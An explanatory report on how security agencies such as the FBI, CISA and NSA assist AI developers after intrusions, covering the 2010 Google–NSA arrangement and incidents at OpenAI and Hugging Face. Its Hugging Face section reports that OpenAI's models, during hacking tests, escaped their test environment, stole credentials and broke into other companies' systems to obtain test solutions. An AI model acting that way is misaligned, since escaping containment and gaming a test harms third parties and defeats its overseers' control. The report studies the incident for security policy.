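# Government security agencies helping private AI developers respond to intrusions: benefits, costs and safeguards

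## Who responds when an AI developer is broken into

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a company's computers, accounts or premises. Incident response is the work of detecting the intruder, containing the damage, finding out what happened and recovering. A private AI developer can do this work with its own staff, hire a specialist firm, or call in a security agency, meaning a public body that investigates crime, defends networks or gathers intelligence. Agencies sometimes know more about an attacker than anyone in the private sector, and they have legal powers that no company has. Several also conduct surveillance, and an agency that helps search a company's systems may see much of what is stored there.

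### What intruders want

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI developer is usually its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why. Producing weights takes training data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing, at a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs the model's architecture, which may be deducible from the weights, and enough computing to generate answers. RAND priced that computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

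In a later report, RAND found research secrets much harder to contain than weights, because techniques and design know-how sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Intruders mostly want credentials (passwords, keys, login tokens) as a way to reach the other targets. Some intruders try to get hired. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that people using false identities have sought jobs there, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*.

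A developer that runs a chatbot also holds what its users have typed, including medical worries, draft contracts, unreleased source code and accounts of quarrels with an employer. If an investigator copies one of the developer's machines, the copy may include the private writing of people who know nothing about the intrusion. Email providers and hospitals are in much the same position, but at most other companies, such as a turbine maker whose drawings have been copied, the evidence belongs mostly to the company itself.

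### The possible responders

The company's own security team responds first and normally stays in charge. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, the federal government typically leaves a private victim to manage the effects on its own business. Large developers have accordingly recruited former government security officials. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a two-time former deputy director of the CIA. Smaller companies can manage alone too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, ran its own forensic analysis after an intrusion in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

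Private response firms work under contract and answer to the client. They have seen many intrusions, and the client can largely decide in advance what information they may share and with whom. They cannot arrest anyone or compel a hosting company to produce records, and they have no access of their own to classified intelligence.

PPD-41 divides the US government's response into three parts. The FBI leads "threat response", which goes after the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security, today through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), leads "asset response", which protects the victim's systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for "intelligence support". Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* includes an official comparison with arson, in which the asset responders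 are the firefighters and the threat responders are the police.

A company that reports an intrusion to the FBI as a crime is also reporting it to an intelligence agency. In its Cyber Strategy of September 2026, the FBI described itself as the only member of the US intelligence community with broad authority over both criminal and national security threats at home. The same intrusion can be a crime and an act of espionage, and the bureau says it uses whichever authority best disrupts the attacker at a given stage.

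CISA defends civilian networks and does not prosecute anyone. CISA's *Cyber Incident Response* lists four kinds of engagement: remote assistance, advisory deployment, remote deployment and on-site deployment. The service is for government bodies and critical infrastructure sectors, so an AI developer would probably have to qualify through the information technology sector. CISA may not be able to send many people. It has lost roughly a third of its staff, according to a figure from the news site Nextgov cited in The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). In October 2026 it promised to review its services but did not say which would receive less.

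The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence, chiefly from communications, and defends the government's national security systems. It opened an AI Security Center in 2023. Nakasone, then the NSA's director, said the centre would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property and work with companies to "prevent and eradicate" them, according to DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center*. The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, in line with a September 2026 presidential order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On its *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, the NSA describes the centre's field as national security systems and the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the military. This does not give the centre a general role in responding to intrusions at private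 firms, though it may cover a developer with defence contracts.

Intelligence agencies usually pass what they know to a victim through someone else. The centre that coordinates intelligence support under PPD-41 supplies the other agencies. It "does not work with the affected entity", according to CISA's fact sheet *DHS Role in Cyber Incident Response*.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests AI models. Its announced tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, as Investing News Network reported in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI does not respond to incidents, but a developer may well know its staff before it knows anyone at the FBI.

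Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and helps with serious incidents, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A British company that asks the NCSC for help is therefore dealing with an intelligence agency, whereas an American company can ask CISA for defensive help without dealing directly with the NSA.

### An assisted response, step by step

CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024), which was not meant as a manual, groups the work into detection, response and post-incident activities. In practice, an assisted response has about nine overlapping steps.

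The response often starts with a warning from the agency. The FBI says it finds compromised organisations through its intelligence collection and often contacts them before they know of any problem. *What to Do When the FBI Informs You of a Data Breach*, by the private response firm Kroll, likens this to arriving home and finding fire engines outside. The agency needs no company data to give the warning, and it may be unwilling to explain how it knows.

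The next step is triage, which means working out how bad the intrusion is and which machines matter. The company knows its own systems, while the agency may know whether the same group has hit anyone else. Federal agencies also grade the incident on a severity scale. An incident at level three or above is "significant", meaning likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public safety or similar interests, and the agencies may then form a joint coordination group. At this stage the agency has only the company's description of the intrusion. In *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting*, CISA asks for the vulnerabilities exploited, the attacker's methods, how the company discovered the intrusion and what the damage was. Under PPD-41, the first federal agency to learn of an incident must rapidly notify the other relevant ones, so a company that reports to one agency should assume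 that others will find out.

The company can then share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as an internet address the attacker used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The agency compares them with its records from other cases and may send back more indicators for the company to look for on its network. Indicators describe the attacker and rarely contain anything about users, unless the intruder worked through a user's account.

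Copying logs and disks is a much larger step. The FBI says in *Preparing for a Cyber Incident*, a handout for companies, that it often seeks "only log files and images of affected machines". A disk image is a complete copy of a machine's storage. If the intruder reached a server that stores conversations, the image includes them, and a chatbot service's logs may too. The FBI concedes that sensitive third-party data is sometimes mixed in with the evidence, and says that its people work with the company's technicians to find traces of the intrusion while trying to avoid the rest. In return, the company gets skilled forensic work and the government gets evidence for a prosecution. Giving an agency a copy also creates another place from which the data can be stolen. In December 2026 US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching sensitive networks that the FBI and CIA use, according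 to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

Responders search the network for the intruder's tools, altered accounts and odd behaviour until they find the root cause. CISA offers this service, and the FBI can send its Cyber Action Team, a rapid-response group of agents, computer scientists and analysts. Under PPD-41, field staff may work at the victim's premises. The access the company grants determines what they can see, which on a live network could include model weights, source code and stored conversations. Searches also tend to widen. According to Police1, a trade site for police officers, the FBI's first review of a victim's data commonly points to other equipment and logs that may be useful as evidence.

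A government should have its clearest advantage in attribution, which means identifying who carried out the intrusion. The FBI says that attribution is strongest when it combines its own evidence with intelligence holdings, foreign partners' intelligence, data from private companies and victims' reports. Knowing who the attacker is helps the company understand why it was a target and whether the attacker is likely to come back. Attribution may require nothing new from the company, but more people, including some in other agencies, may read what it has already supplied.

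Eviction means closing the intruder's accounts, replacing passwords and keys, and rebuilding machines, preferably all at once so that the intruder has no other way back in. The company or its contractor does most of this. CISA can advise, but checking that the intruder has gone requires seeing much the same parts of the network as the search did. An investigator may learn more by watching the intruder for another week, while the company wants him out. PPD-41 directs responders to balance investigative and national security needs against a quick return to normal operations, without specifying which should take priority.

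Acting against an attacker's infrastructure is almost entirely the government's job. When the FBI cannot make arrests, it takes attackers' infrastructure and money and dismantles their tools, its cyber chief Brett Leatherman said in remarks reported by MeriTalk. That division of roles is changing. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump announced in August 2026 that federal law enforcement may work with private firms on offensive strikes against foreign hackers. A seized server may still hold the stolen files, so an agency could obtain a developer's weights or its users' conversations without asking the developer for them.

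The last step is review. If the agencies formed a coordination group, CISA's draft plan requires a report on the group's response within 30 days. The company does its own review and may want to ask what data the agencies still hold. The law determines how long they may keep that data and what else they may do with it.

The FBI says that it limits collection strictly to the crime and uses the least intrusive method feasible. It also says that in every engagement its staff "capture, analyze, and disseminate information" to protect victims and to plan further operations. The two statements are compatible, but the second means that a victim's data serves purposes beyond that victim's recovery.

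### Four degrees of involvement

A company need not accept every step. Its real choice is how far to let an agency in, and four degrees cover most cases.

| Degree | What the agency receives | Exposure of users' conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Telling an agency | A description of the intrusion and a contact person | None, if the company writes with care |
| Sharing indicators | Technical traces of the attacker | Slight |
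| Handing over logs or disk images | Copies of whatever the affected machines recorded or stored | Possibly large, and hard to undo |
| Admitting agency staff to the network | A live view, within the access granted | Potentially everything the staff can reach |

A company exposes far more when it gives an agency disk images than when it gives only indicators, and it can take that step without much thought. NACD's *Incident Response and Reporting to FBI*, guidance from an association of company directors, lists useful things to report, from attackers' internet addresses and ransom notes to logs, machine images and forensic reports, without marking the difference. The developer's own team or a hired firm can instead examine the images and pass on only the indicators and a timeline. This keeps conversations inside the company, but the agency cannot spot what the company's people have missed.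 That may matter little if the intruder is a criminal gang, but it could matter a great deal if the intruder is a foreign intelligence service, because an agency may be the only one able to recognise its methods.

All four degrees are voluntary. CISA describes its plan as voluntary for everyone outside the federal government, and the FBI works with a victim's response firm only as the victim permits. Disclosure is compelled when a court issues a warrant, a grand jury issues a subpoena, or a statute requires the company to report a breach by a deadline. An agency can obtain the same log file either way, and a single case can involve both. Investigators who start with volunteered data may need records from a third party, such as the developer's cloud provider, and may use a court order to get them. Companies also commonly worry that information they share will reach regulators. The FBI says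 it generally does not share incident information with regulators and refers them to the victim, which offers some reassurance but no guarantee.

The rules for reporting breaches at AI companies may soon change. A White House task force under the Director of National Intelligence has 120 days to make recommendations, and its work includes how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

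### RAND's five security levels

How much a developer needs an agency's help depends largely on who is attacking. The usual terms for this come from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts, six of them national security officials. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from phishing to armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the most capable attacker that a system could probably stop.

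| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic incident response |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
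| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5, the top security level, was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since begun to turn that level into requirements for data centres. Press reports in December 2026, including Protothema's summary of Financial Times reporting, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three.

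RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some believed SL3 measures would hold off everyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the pessimists are right, even a very well-defended developer should plan for a foreign intelligence service getting in. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, but RAND warned that weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose own intelligence services have a history of such operations at home.

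## Google, the National Security Agency and the 2010 intrusion

In January 2010, Google reportedly called in the NSA after an intrusion. This is the best-documented early case of a technology company turning to an intelligence agency for such help. Like a chatbot developer today, Google owned code that intruders wanted and stored the private writing of well over a hundred million people. Public knowledge of the arrangement comes mostly from newspapers' unnamed sources and from a lawsuit in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research group in Washington, tried and failed to obtain the records.

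### The intrusion

Google detected the intrusion in mid-December 2009 and disclosed it on 12 January 2010. In Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), David Drummond, the company's chief legal officer, wrote that an attack from China had led to the theft of intellectual property and at least twenty other large companies had faced similar attacks. He did not say what the stolen property was. Industry experts cited in AFP's *Google, US intel teaming up to fight cyberattacks* (2010) said the intruders were after the source code of Google's applications, and put the number of other targets above thirty. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

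Google believed that the intruders mainly wanted to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that they had largely failed. They seem to have reached two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was created, but not the text of any message. While investigating, Google also found that outsiders had routinely been entering the accounts of dozens of other people who campaigned for human rights in China. It attributed this to phishing or to malware on the users' own computers, not to a breach at Google.

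The Chinese government denied involvement, and outside researchers disagreed about the technical evidence. *Google to Partner with NSA for Cyber-Security* (Prince, 2010) reports that the security firm McAfee traced some of the machines used in the attacks to the United States and Taiwan. A researcher at another firm, SecureWorks, found that one of the malicious programs contained an algorithm from a Chinese-language paper, but critics replied that the code had circulated outside China for years. The NSA's foreign intelligence might have helped determine who was responsible.

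### The reported agreement

Drummond wrote only that Google was working with "the relevant U.S. authorities". The NSA's role became public on 4 February, when the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* reported that Google had contacted the agency soon after the attack. The NSA does not seem to have warned Google. A person familiar with the investigation said the agency's officials had heard only rumours until Google went public, according to Fox News, which cited the *Journal*'s report.

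EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* cites the *Journal*'s report that the NSA's general counsel drafted a "cooperative research and development agreement" within 24 hours of Google's announcement. The agreement authorised the NSA to "examine some of the data related to the intrusion into Google's systems". eWeek reported that the FBI and the NSA sent officials to work with the company.

Newspapers disagreed on whether the deal was complete. According to eWeek's summary of the *Journal* article, the two sides finalised it within a day, but three weeks later AFP, drawing on the *Post* and the *New York Times*, described it as still in the works. The two sides may have quickly reached a narrow agreement and then discussed a wider one, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Neither side published a text.

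The agreement had an odd legal basis for incident response. According to the *Times*, as summarised in ABA Journal's *Google Seeks Help from Spy Agency on Hack Attacks, Raising Privacy Concerns*, it rested on the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, which lets the government work with a company on a specific project meant to bring government-developed technology to market. That purpose has little to do with what data an intelligence agency may take from a victim's computers and retain. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the *Post* that companies already had statutory authority to share information with the government to protect their property. Congress later debated at length how far that authority should extend.

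AFP gives the fullest account of what each side would do. The NSA would look for weaknesses in Google's hardware and software, judge how sophisticated the adversary was and help Google understand how the intruders were getting in. Google would describe the types of malicious code it had found, without handing over related proprietary data. A senior defence official told the *Post* that he would ask a company seeking help what it knew about events on its systems, which deficiencies the attackers had used and what they had done. A company can answer these questions in conversation, without giving the agency any files.

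According to Prince, the *Post*'s sources also said that the terms would let the two organisations share information without breaking the law or Google's privacy policies, and that the NSA would not view users' searches or email accounts. This may well have been true, but the sources were anonymous and neither party confirmed it. The details are also unclear, because "some of the data" could mean a short list of indicators of compromise or a complete image of a server's disk. The intruders had gone after Gmail, so the useful evidence probably included logs of who had opened which accounts and when. A promise not to read email would not necessarily cover those logs.

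It is unclear what Google wanted from the NSA. *Does Google want NSA's expertise or its secrecy?*, a blog post that compared the coverage, noted that the *Post* reported that identifying the attackers was not Google's main aim, while the *Times* reported that it was one of its motives. The *Times* added that the NSA had no statutory authority to run such an investigation. The Department of Homeland Security would have been the more natural choice, but asking it for help might have encouraged the government to regulate Google's services.

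No public record establishes whether the NSA's help worked. Drummond's post of 12 January described improvements that Google had already made to its infrastructure using its own findings. The lawyers were only then starting to draft, according to the *Journal*'s timetable.

### EPIC's objections and the replies

On the day the newspaper reports appeared, EPIC asked the NSA for its records. EPIC's executive director, Marc Rotenberg, objected above all to the secrecy. He told the *Times* that Google and the NSA were making a "secret agreement" that could affect the privacy of millions of people around the world. He also told AFP that the agency had a long history of bending the rules on privacy.

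EPIC also suspected that the NSA had influenced Google's decisions about encryption. Until January 2010, Gmail encrypted the traffic between users' computers and Google's servers only if users turned on a setting that was hard to find. EPIC had complained about this to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, in March 2009, and 37 researchers and academics wrote to Google's chief executive about it that June. Google made encryption the default on 13 January 2010, the day after it disclosed the intrusion. EPIC wanted to know whether the NSA had contributed to the long delay, since an agency that intercepts communications benefits when they are unencrypted. Its complaint gives no evidence that the NSA did. Google switched to default encryption just as it and the NSA were reportedly drawing up their agreement, which if anything counts against the suspicion.

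*Tell Google*, a campaign page from the ACLU of Northern California, raised a related worry by asking what assurance there was that the NSA would fix any flaws it found instead of using them to reach personal data. An agency that both defends systems and gathers intelligence can have a use for an unrepaired flaw, so a company that shows it one has to trust it to put defence first.

In its request, EPIC put the number of people affected at roughly 146 million, the number of monthly Gmail users in 2009. This figure counts everyone whose mail Google held, but under the reported terms, the number whose data reached the NSA could have been very small. The scale of Gmail's use still explains why EPIC thought the public had a claim to see those terms.

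Richard Clarke, a senior national security official under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush, said there was probably no significant privacy concern in Google's relationship with the NSA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Privacy group sues to get records about NSA-Google relationship* (2010). James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called such work "the other side of the NSA" and said companies often asked the agency to look over their code, in remarks that IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals, relayed from the *Times*. Lewis thought it unlikely that personal data would change hands, but said he was assuming this and had no direct knowledge.

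Both men knew how agencies like the NSA work, so their view deserves some weight, but they were estimating what the agreement probably contained. Clarke suggested that Google and the NSA could let an outside group check. Lewis acknowledged that the NSA still had to overcome consumers' distrust, because it had enlisted telephone companies in surveillance without warrants after the attacks of September 2001. When asked about the relationship for the same article, the NSA would neither confirm nor deny it, and Google declined to comment.

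### EPIC v. NSA

EPIC used the Freedom of Information Act to request any agreement between the NSA and Google on cyber security, all communications between them about Gmail, and any records of the NSA's role in Google's decision not to routinely encrypt its cloud services. The NSA replied on 10 March 2010 that it worked with "a broad range of commercial partners" but could neither confirm nor deny a relationship with Google on these matters (quoted in National Security Agency, *Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2010).

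Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency refused to say whether any existed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's coverage of EPIC's case.

EPIC appealed within the NSA in May, arguing that the agency had given no facts to support its refusal and could black out anything truly sensitive. It received no answer and sued in September. A district judge ruled for the NSA in July 2011, and on 11 May 2012 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court in Washington agreed, in an opinion by Judge Brown (2012), *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*.

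She started with a 1959 statute under which no law can require the NSA to disclose its functions or any information about its activities. The NSA does not have to show that a particular disclosure would cause harm, because Congress settled that question when it passed the statute. She still had to decide whether merely confirming or denying that records existed would reveal an NSA activity.

The NSA argued that confirming or denying an agreement with Google would reveal information about the threats it had seen. The government systems it defends depend largely on commercial technology, and its motion said it would make an agreement with Google only if it had decided that a weakness in Google's technology could harm those systems. Confirming an agreement would therefore imply that the NSA had seen such a threat, and a foreign intelligence service might learn which of its operations had worried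 the agency. A denial would reveal less, since the NSA could have dealt with a threat without Google, but it would still narrow the possibilities. Judge Brown found it sufficient that any answer "might reveal" whether the NSA considered the incident a threat.

EPIC had a good reply for some of the records. If Google had written to the NSA unprompted, the letter would reveal what Google thought but nothing about the agency's own assessment. Brown answered that any such letter in the NSA's files would be evidence of an interaction, which is an activity no matter who started it. This part of the ruling depends more on the breadth of the statute than on any danger of exposing a threat assessment.

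She added, as a practical reason, that companies "might hesitate or decline to contact the agency" if they knew their approaches could become public, which would make the NSA's defensive work harder. The concern was realistic, as Fox News reported in 2010 that companies had grown more reluctant to work with the NSA for fear of losing their customers' trust. But the ruling protects a company only against records requests, and in Google's case newspapers reported the story within a month.

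EPIC also pointed out that the press had reported the collaboration widely and that a former NSA director had called such partnerships inevitable. Brown held that only an official acknowledgement by the agency could lift the secrecy. The secrecy applied even though the records concerned defence rather than spying, because the statute does not distinguish between the NSA's missions. Purely defensive help that a company accepts from the NSA therefore falls under the same secrecy as the agency's intelligence gathering.

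In an ordinary records case, the agency admits that it has documents, and the judge can demand an itemised list or read them in private. Chazen (2014) points out in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, a law review note on the ruling, that neither check is available after a Glomar response, in which the agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has records. The judge sees just the agency's own explanation, which need only be logical or plausible. Chazen thought the decision was legally sound and useful to companies that need help, but too broad. He argued that the court treated every contact with a private company as a protected activity, which made it harder to hold companies to account for poor security.

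The 1959 statute covers only the NSA. Other agencies have to rely on other exemptions, and Chazen notes that in 2011 the same appeals court overturned a lower court's approval of a Glomar response by the FBI. So a company's choice of agency affects how much the public can later find out. The ruling did not forbid Google to publish the agreement. Proposals for transparency rules often start with what the company can disclose, since the NSA cannot be made to disclose it.

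The lawsuit produced no documents, so it cannot settle whether the NSA misused anything it received from Google. In October 2013, within four years of describing the NSA as Google's helper against an intruder, the press reported that the NSA had itself hacked Google's data centres. EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google and Yahoo for letting it happen. Techdirt's *Privacy Groups Want The Government To Investigate Google Over The NSA's Hacking* (2013) ridiculed that demand. The press reports made the question of misuse more pressing, but they are not evidence about the data from 2010.

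## Intrusions at AI developers from 2023 to 2026 and who was told

Secrecy around Google's dealings with the NSA leaves the most important questions about the 2010 case unanswered. The public record of recent incidents at AI developers is fuller because companies, prosecutors and the agencies themselves have published accounts. Four incidents between 2023 and 2026 bear on when developers tell an agency and what the agency then does. OpenAI was involved in all four, and in one the intrusion was carried out by its own software.

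### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two unnamed people who knew about it. The Star also ran the article, under the title *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The theft is consistent with RAND's later finding that research secrets are harder to contain than model weights.

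OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports*. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

The executives also saw no danger to national security, since they thought the hacker was acting alone and not for another country's government. The FBI might have been able to test that belief against its records of other cases. The executives may well have been right, and nothing published since contradicts them. But their belief does not explain why OpenAI made no criminal report, since breaking into a company's computers is a crime that the FBI investigates even when the intruder is a private individual.

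The decision also reflected what the industry then thought a thief could do with stolen AI. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the *Times* in 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm if someone else obtained it. Few developers would say that now. When OpenAI found a recording device in its offices in 2026, it called protecting its technology "a matter of national importance".

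After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm, sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. As reported, the memo was about the company's defences, not its decision against telling the FBI.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company had fired him for leaking other information and argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the alleged leak was to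 journalists. The two sides seem to agree that leaking was the stated reason but disagree about whether it was the real one, and outsiders can't tell from the published statements who is right.

Much about the breach is still unknown, including who noticed it, how long the hacker had access and how OpenAI concluded that the hacker was acting alone. The *Times* was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement when it published the story, and disclosed this in the article. But in the replies that the *Times* printed, OpenAI did not dispute that the breach had happened or that the company had kept it from the FBI.

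### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was much more open about its intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, had entered part of the company's production systems through a malicious dataset. The agent collected credentials, moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend, and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

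The agent belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. Five days after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. Reuters used interviews to reconstruct much of the sequence of events in an article that The Straits Times carried as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI later gave its own timeline, which the software developer Willison (2026) summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

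| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 9 July | OpenAI's agent tries to leave its test environment | The Straits Times |
| 11 to 13 July | The agent is inside Hugging Face's systems | The Straits Times |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face has closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice, and OpenAI gets in touch to ask about the attack's effects | Hugging Face; Willison |
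| 18 to 19 July | OpenAI's staff find signs of the escape in their own logs and start revoking credentials | The Straits Times; Willison |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to help revoke more credentials, learns that they are already revoked, and realises that its own agent was the intruder | Willison |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI |

Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face were first in contact. Reuters put it on or around 20 July, citing Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people, while OpenAI's timeline lists an enquiry on 16 July. Wolf and the others may not have known of the earlier message, or may not have counted it because neither company knew at the time that OpenAI was involved. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked to describe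 them.

OpenAI also wrote that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. That claim is consistent with the rest of the record if it refers to the search of the logs on 18 and 19 July. By then Hugging Face had detected the agent, removed it and publicly disclosed it.

Hugging Face called law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was. Its notice mentions "law enforcement agencies" without naming them, but Reuters' sources said it had called the FBI. The exact day of the call and what the FBI did with the report are not public. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities and had been transparent about its findings, according to Business Standard. Hugging Face was reporting as the victim, while OpenAI had run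 the software that broke in and might be legally liable for the damage.

No public account describes an agency helping to contain the intrusion or identify the intruder. Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which uses language models to sort real alarms from noise, raised the alert. The company used AI tools to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, rebuild the timeline, extract indicators of compromise and list the credentials that the agent had touched. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of days. It also hired outside forensic specialists.

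Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, so none of the attacker's data or the credentials mentioned in it left the company.

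For a company with enough computing power, this makes an agency's forensic help a weaker reason to hand over logs and disks, but it does not replace attribution. On 16 July Hugging Face still could not tell which model had powered the agent or who was running it. OpenAI's internal logs provided the answer. Foreign intelligence would probably have helped little, since the operator was an American company that did not know what its own software was doing. The FBI might have been able to trace the agent by demanding records from the public web services the agent had used, but there is no sign that it did so before OpenAI worked out what had happened.

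OpenAI also hired private help. Since early in the response, the security company CrowdStrike had been checking OpenAI's account of what the models did. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to assess the models' behaviour. It said that both would publish the terms and scope of their work, along with their findings. Google and the NSA never published the terms of their 2010 arrangement. Publishing the terms lets outsiders see what the assessors could look at, but it does not make the assessors independent, because OpenAI chose them both.

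At first, Hugging Face, the victim, published far more about the intrusion than OpenAI, the company that caused it. In late July Hugging Face released a 23-page report, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted with the short update that OpenAI issued at about the same time. During the incident, OpenAI's models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI said in its update that it would notify the owners of affected services directly. The FBI often warns further victims, but in this case OpenAI took on that task.

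It remains unclear whether Hugging Face gave the FBI more than a description of the intrusion. When it published its first notice, it was still checking whether the agent had reached customer or partner data, so any logs it gave the FBI that week might have contained material it had not yet assessed.

### The recording device in OpenAI's offices

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI called the FBI, and the call led to the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at the company as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet been tried.

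According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's staff found the recorder around 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. They worked out that it had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. People often used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to attend those meetings, but security cameras recorded him near the room on several earlier dates.

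An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) said that the company had used its models to understand the device and where it came from, had identified the employee who planted it and had referred the matter to the FBI. The statement does not include the date of the referral. On 5 October, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag that Alfozan had left unattended and found his identification and a similar recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, nine days after the first device was found.

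The bureau could then search Alfozan's home and devices, which OpenAI could not do. Mint reported that the searches turned up similar components and photographs of other parts of the offices. A prosecutor, Nick Parker, later told the court that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one device and that dozens of them allegedly captured meetings at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. If that is correct, the FBI found out how much had leaked, which the company could not have learned from an encrypted recorder and its own cameras. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

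In the complaint, prosecutors also cite chatbot prompts about building, hiding and remotely operating an audio recorder, sent between 24 and 30 September from an account associated with Alfozan's wife. CBS News did not name the chatbot or explain how investigators obtained the prompts. They may have come from a seized device, from a warrant served on the provider or, if the account was with OpenAI, from the victim itself. A developer that is the victim of a crime and also holds a suspect's conversations would have to decide what to volunteer and what to withhold until a court orders its release.

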